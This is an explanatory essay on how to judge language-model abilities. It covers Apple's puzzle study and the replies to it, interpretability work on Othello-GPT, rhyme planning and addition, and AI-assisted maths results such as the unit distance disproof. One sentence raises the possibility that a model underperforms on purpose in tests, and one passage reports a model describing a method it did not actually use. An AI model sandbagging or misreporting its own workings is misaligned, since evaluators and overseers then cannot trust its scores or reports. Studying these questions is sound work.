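In June 2025, some of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that language models can't reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces.

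| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
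| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks to match a given arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on large ones. Near the size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although most were far below their output limits. Including the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping.

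### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to The Decoder, later called the comment a joke filled with errors. But the reply makes two objections that anyone can check.

Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's program scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper, but the reason they gave was that a larger boat would change the nature of the puzzle.

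The other objection is that long solutions don't fit in a model's output. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at roughly 10 tokens per move, but Claude and DeepSeek could write only 64,000. The revised paper stops at 12 disks. But the models had already begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40. Gary Marcus, who defended Apple's paper, therefore has good reason to call the output limit only a "partial truth" (*Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*).

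Lawsen concedes in a revised version that the collapse comes before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested this on Tower of Hanoi by separating failures in which the output stated that the answer would be too long from other failures. Failures with such a statement made up 73 percent of the total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

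Language models did this sorting, and they saw such a statement in 21 percent of the cases where human readers saw none. The lowest figures could therefore consist entirely of false alarms. Some models may also have been right to stop. By the paper's own estimate, Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, or 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, and they could write only 64,000. (The paper nevertheless reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of these puzzles, so the estimate may be too high.)

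Igbinedion and colleagues call this behaviour "context anxiety" and write that models worry. This is anthropomorphism, the opposite error to anthropocentric bias, which means reading human traits into a model's output without enough evidence. Their method detects statements about length, and those statements can predict failure whether or not the model feels anything.

Lawsen also concludes that a model understood the solution and chose not to finish, because it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But a model could write that even if it were unable to continue correctly. A tester can check by asking it to continue.

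### Why accuracy collapses as disks are added

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, steady error rate makes accuracy fall steeply. The table compares the accuracy that Igbinedion and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o4-mini with the accuracy we would expect if the model got each move wrong 0.15 percent of the time, a rate chosen to fit the measurements.

| Disks | Moves | Measured accuracy | Expected accuracy |
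|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 95% | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 83% | 83% |
| 8 | 255 | 61% | 68% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 4% | 0.2% |

The match shows that accuracy can collapse without the problems reaching a size at which the model can no longer reason. It doesn't prove that o4-mini's errors were evenly spread.

If small errors are the problem, catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves. For each move, their system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

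*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves. The puzzle needs 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 34 percent. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99 percent. The real system used relatively small models that weren't reasoning models, and it also discarded badly formatted answers. It completed the puzzle without an error.

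Splitting the puzzle into smaller steps isn't always enough for a model to solve it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, without voting, and it still failed consistently when the puzzle had about eight or more disks.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that a model makes more than half the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such mistakes in the puzzle Checkers Jumping, even though their prompts explained how to solve it. At a few positions, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 usually knew which checker to move but wrote down the resulting row with one checker too many or too few. These positions mostly differed between models. GPT-5.2 was right only 50 percent of the time when it started at one of them, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore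 built a system that looks several moves ahead. With it, GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves.

### What survives of Apple's result

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand wants to see whether the student understands it. This is a good reason to exclude tools when testing what a model can do unaided, but someone who wants the puzzle solved can let the model write a program.

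Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river-crossing tests using only solvable puzzles. The models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved these puzzles easily and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That result is less impressive than the puzzle's size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating a simple pattern for 197 crossings.

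Newer models did better on Blocks World too. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded on its versions of the puzzle and wrote more before answering when the solution was longer.

Apple's result still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures in a single answer without tools. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and again reported a collapse. This unreliability matters to anyone who wants an unaided model to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. The evidence doesn't support the broader conclusion that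 the models can't reason, or set a limit for later models or for systems that check their work.

### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

In 2024, many people noticed that chatbots would say "strawberry" has two r's. This is partly because models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A model might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. To count the r's, it has to have learned from its training text which letters each token contains, so the task is harder for the model than for someone who can see the letters.

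But tokens don't explain why a model that can spell the word still miscounts. It may have answered before spelling the word out, or it may be bad at counting. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can write the letters with spaces between them, then ask the model to number each *r* before it gives a total. If spacing the letters fixes the mistake, tokens were probably the cause. Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest that counting can be a problem too, because their models lost track of identical checkers even though the prompt listed each one separately.

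Current assistants normally answer the strawberry question correctly. They can spell the word out first or run a line of code, but they may also have learned the answer from the web, where it is now common. A better test would use a few hundred unfamiliar or invented words. Even a model that failed this test might be good at finding errors in contracts, which rarely requires counting letters.

### What to do after a failed test

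1. **Check the question and the grading.** Make sure that a solution exists and fits within the output limit, and read some of the answers marked wrong. A model that says a puzzle is impossible may be right.
2. **Vary the prompt and the format.** Use several wordings, add worked examples and try different starting points. If the model succeeds with some of them, the first result was partly about the prompt.
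3. **Allow tools and more computing.** If the model succeeds only with code, the deployed system has the ability, but the model may not have it unaided.
4. **Try fine-tuning.** If a little extra training makes the model succeed, it was probably close to having the ability already. After a lot of training, it may have learned something new.
5. **Test people under the same limits.** Give them the same instructions, examples, time and tools.
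6. **Repeat the test on the newest model.** Keep the questions and grading the same, so that any change comes from the model.

Fine-tuning results need a comparison group. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model from OpenAI on correct Tower of Hanoi solutions that never said the answer would be too long. On a different task, finding paths through small grids, the model went from 1 correct answer out of 30 to 9. But a copy trained on all the correct solutions, including those that mentioned length, got 7 right. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on correct solutions, not from leaving out the ones that mentioned length.

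Comparisons with humans can also be unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. Apple's paper has no human scores for its puzzles. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus grants that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that we invented computers to do such tasks reliably. That is a fair standard for a product, but failing to meet it doesn't show that a model can't reason, unless we also say that the people who make those mistakes can't reason.

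A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score can understate its ability even after all these checks.

### When repeated failure is good evidence

A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have succeeded. Repeated failures are stronger evidence than one. After 25 failures in a row, a success rate of up to about 11 percent is still plausible, and after 300, up to about 1 percent.

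More attempts don't help if they all share the same flaw. A model would fail 300 times at a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution. It is better to use methods that would fail for different reasons. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has an ability, and that each method would reveal the ability 60 percent of the time if the model has it. After one method fails, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 29 percent. After five independent methods fail, it is about 1 percent. Methods are rarely fully independent, so the real figure would be higher.

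Failure is the strongest evidence that a model can't do a task when the model succeeds on easier versions, clearly attempts the hard ones, and still fails with good prompts, enough computing and plenty of training. The small transformers that couldn't learn to find a path through a star-shaped network come close to meeting these conditions. But the same kind of model learned the task when it could write the path backwards, so the failure is evidence about only one way of doing the task.

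A failure in one model is also weak evidence about another, which may have different training, more computing or better methods, such as checking its work. Even models from the same period can differ widely. In Igbinedion and colleagues' tests with eight disks, accuracy ranged from 22 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 61 percent for o4-mini. One model's failure therefore can't establish that no language model can do a task, although one model's reliable success would refute that claim.

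## Use evidence from inside the model

Testing a model on new questions can show whether it has only memorised its answers, but it isn't always obvious which questions to try. We can also find out by examining the model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. Once we know the method, we can predict where it should work and where it should fail.

Harding and Sharadin allow for evidence from inside the model in their account of capability. A test can require the model to represent certain facts about the input, or carry out a certain computation, on the way to a correct answer.

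### Probes and interventions

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict some fact about the text, such as whether it is in French. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations contain information about that fact.

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle to "full" doesn't make the car go any further. To test whether the activations matter, researchers use an intervention, which means they change the activations and observe the output. If changing the activations from "French" to "English" makes the model continue in English, those activations affect what it writes. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence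 than a probe.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why a probe that predicts a model's future tokens isn't enough to show that the model plans. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but writing that series doesn't require a plan.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs flip to the player's colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one move can flip discs in several directions at once. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour a disc is now.

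Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 percent.

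They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time.

| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 26.7% | 25.4% |
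| Othello-GPT | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so probes on it do better than guessing. But the nonlinear probe did not do well on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They had to do this in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that no legal game can reach, but on 1,000 such boards the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

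Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's poor results that the model didn't represent the board in a simple way. But that probe was trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained on that distinction could recover the board, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that the models represented the board in very similar ways.

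*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates its internal record of the board after each move and then uses it to find the legal moves. A 2024 analysis instead described the model's computations as a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules. Both accounts could be right, since such rules could together keep a fairly accurate record of the board.

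### Rhymes planned in advance

Commercial language models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million units called features, which often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "rabbit". They traced how the features influenced each other, then checked their conclusions by intervening in the real model.

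In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

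The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote about "the peaceful night". With the "green" feature active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

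"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not plan every rhyme, or the partial copy of the model used in the analysis may lack the necessary features.

### Do other models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. Forward planning means something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to write it. Backward planning means the same representation also changes the earlier words to prepare for the later one. They tested for both in Qwen-3, a family of open models, in versions with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

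One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article must be "an" if the next noun is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features made "an" more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. This is backward planning, because the upcoming noun affects the choice of article, but it extends only one word ahead.

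The models planned much less in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. To see whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed its last word and had the model finish the line again with the new rhyme still active. The model was no more likely to produce a suitable word than when it finished the original line. The models mostly seemed to retrieve the first line's rhyme as they approached the end of the second. In a small minority of couplets, they had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night".

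*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break can find information about the upcoming rhyme in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. This fits with planning, but a probe alone can't show that the models use the information.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the result for Claude in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Activating a new rhyme word at the line break made the models start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change. Jacopin then replaced everything a model had computed at the line break with what it had computed for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

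Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and he used a different method to find their features. But the difference in method can't explain why replacing everything at the line break had so little effect, so these small models probably don't store a plan there. The evidence for planning whole lines therefore comes mainly from one larger model.

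### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One set of features estimates the sum as "near 92". Another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method people learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features showed no sign of this method. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it got an answer.

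The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic. In one list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses part of its addition method in very different contexts, as we would expect if it had learned something more general than a list of sums.

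### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about several other language models. They found many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as activating when one of the numbers is in a certain range. Each rule supports some answers over others, and together the rules usually favour the correct one.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by the type of rule they follow and found that the rules together explained most of the models' accuracy. Switching off a few rules that applied to a problem sharply reduced accuracy, and this was true throughout training. They concluded that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a robust general method. They think improving models' arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train them.

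Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. Their models first learned shortcuts that depend on only a few input tokens, and later added more complicated ones, but never learned the general procedure.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The researchers propose that the models add by rotating around this helix, much as moving a clock's hand nine hours on from 6 brings it to 3. Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects the models' answers to addition and subtraction problems.

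*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the field as still lacking a unified account. Part of the disagreement may come from treating narrow rules and general methods as opposites. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude's two routes heuristics, but the last-digit route needs only 100 memorised combinations to get the last digit right for any two whole numbers, however long. The route that estimates the sum's size is harder to extend, because a rule for sums near 92 doesn't help with sums near 9,200. To predict where a model that uses narrow rules will fail, we need to know which cases those rules cover.

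All of these studies are about answers that models give immediately, without writing out steps or running code.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

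They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A separate program searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered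 Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the task was possible.

An inductive bias probe gives a model a small amount of new training and tests how the model extends what it has learned to other cases. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the model's activations. It can reveal something an ordinary probe would miss, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task.

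The method also gave less favorable results for Othello models. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models on a few examples. A model that relied fully on the board would give the same label to any two sequences of moves that led to the same board, but the models often didn't. They also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained models to report the whole board, the reported boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves.

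Yet learning to predict moves did help with other tasks that depend on the board. A transformer that had already learned Othello correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch. Li and colleagues' finding that the internal board controls which moves a model predicts still stands, but Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the board only partly guides the model when it learns another task.

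They also ran a small test of three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers they had to predict were forces, so the test shows only that they failed to recognise and apply the law in this setting.

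### Why the orbit model missed the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the model's representations of the tokens with an R² of only 0.86. Without a planet's exact position, it is hard for the model to compute the planet's distance from the sun.

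Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Applying Newton's law requires only the last two, which together give the planet's position and speed, but having many more helps in fitting an ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Errors in predicted positions |
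|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Smaller |

The models represented Newton's force almost perfectly when given two positions. When given 100, they represented Kepler's ellipse and made better predictions. A transformer can therefore learn to represent Newton's force from positions alone, but it may not if fitting a curve works better on its training task.

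Liu and colleagues expect the models that represent force to do better in situations unlike their training data, but call this speculation. They used probes rather than interventions, so their evidence shows that the models encoded the force, but not that they used it to make predictions.

### What "predicts the next token" leaves open

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models all produce one token at a time, but Claude sometimes planned a rhyme several words ahead, while the Qwen models usually didn't. Other language models added numbers using many narrow rules. These findings are all consistent with the label "next-token predictor", but none of them follows from it.

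A model can also use several methods at once. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It reached this answer partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". But the model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. "Did it reason or did it remember?" is therefore a false choice, because a model can do both.

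New test questions can show that a model's method fails to generalise, but they usually can't show what the method is. Evidence from inside the model can identify the method. As Gilestro allows, someone could still accept every result here and deny that a model's words have grounded meaning.

### How much to trust these results

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish cases in which it worked, and even there it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The partial copy doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens the model uses. A clear result, such as the planned rhyme, shows that a mechanism exists in at least some cases, but researchers who find no mechanism may have missed it.

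Researchers also have to decide what to look for. The first linear probes for Othello failed because researchers used them to look for black and white, and Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's law only because they already knew it. Nobody has a similar formula for finding errors in contracts.

The results of an intervention also depend on the researcher's choices. Jacopin found that the best strength for an intervention varied by a factor of 25 between setups. In one model, activating a different feature changed the largest increase in a word's probability from 3.5 times the original to 33,860 times. The word's probability was still below 1 percent after the larger increase, so a huge ratio can correspond to almost no change in what the model writes.

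Most of the models are also small or old. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. Outsiders can't examine the activations of most leading models because the companies don't release the weights.

A proposed mechanism is more convincing if it correctly predicts mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should make the answer wrong by ten. For 31 + 42, it might answer 63 or 83 instead of 73. Someone who uses the school method and sometimes forgets to carry would still get this sum right, because it needs no carrying. A tester could give a model thousands of sums that need no carrying and count how many of its wrong answers are off by exactly ten.

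## Weigh new mathematical results

Outsiders can rarely look inside a leading model, but they can check its work. A correct proof of an open problem is especially strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have copied a solution that nobody had. A program such as Lean can check every step, so nobody has to judge the proof by how convincing it sounds. A long proof is also very unlikely to be correct by luck, because it fails if any necessary step is wrong.

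Five questions help to work out what such a result shows:

1. Was it new? The solution may already be in a paper that the people announcing it don't know.
2. Who checked it? A check by people outside the company counts for more. A computer check counts only if the formal statement matches the original problem.
3. How many problems did the model try? One success in two attempts and one in 4,000 imply very different success rates.
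4. What did people contribute? They may have suggested the method or repaired the proof.
5. How far does the result extend to other abilities?

### A false alarm

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" one of Paul Erdős's problems by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

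Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). In his reply on Slashdot, he said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

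Weil's claim fails the first question, so the other four don't apply. Bubeck's original claim was about a different ability, finding existing solutions. This is useful because a solution can be hard to find when its author used different terms or was working on something else.

A list of open problems is therefore weak evidence that a solution is new. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years before. After the false alarm, AI tools helped move about 100 more to "solved", according to Scientific American. Reporting all 100 as AI proofs would have repeated Weil's mistake, because most of that help was again literature search. In at least two cases, though, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

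### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the improvement is slow. Erdős's grids give *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that this must happen in any arrangement.

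In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a positive constant that doesn't depend on *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The model replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems, and used larger ones as the number of points grew.

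Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Another group translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two older theorems as given (*Beyond the Library*, 2026).

The disproof was new, but it used many known ingredients. Number theorists had used similar sequences of number systems for other purposes, and Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objected that the model's paper didn't cite this work properly. Sawin says people may have missed the connection because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same bound. That gives no reason to expect that a sequence of them would help.

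People contributed little to the original proof. One person ran the model and two others checked the result, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked briefly and thought of using larger and larger number systems, but he was daunted because such constructions often fail.

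OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't say how many. Wood points out that a published success doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures matter for estimating how often the model succeeds, or how far to trust its next proof, but they don't make this proof any less correct.

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't say this happened here. To compare problems, he suggests measuring difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the list is *k* bits long and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without hints could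 try all 2^*k* possible lists. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, but here it was worth more because almost everyone expected the conjecture to be true.

Gowers guesses that the list for this problem would be fairly short. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

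*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that worked on the problem after OpenAI's announcement, with internet access turned off. Over 15 rounds, the agents arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a fluke. But the researchers chose a problem they knew a model had solved, so the run doesn't show how often such agents succeed.

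### Four thousand problems

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. If it failed on nine problems for every one it solved, the total cost per solution was ten times as high.

We do know how many problems OpenAI tried for a larger release on 6 October. It gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 fully solved and claims special cases of another 27 percent. By that count, the model made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to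 $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

Mathematicians had left these problems unsolved, so a success rate of 6 percent is a better result than it would be on a school test. A mathematician who wants to try the model on a similar problem can also learn from the rate that the model will probably fail.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for difficult mathematics. They report that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. On 20 November Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted, while several without one had been wrong.

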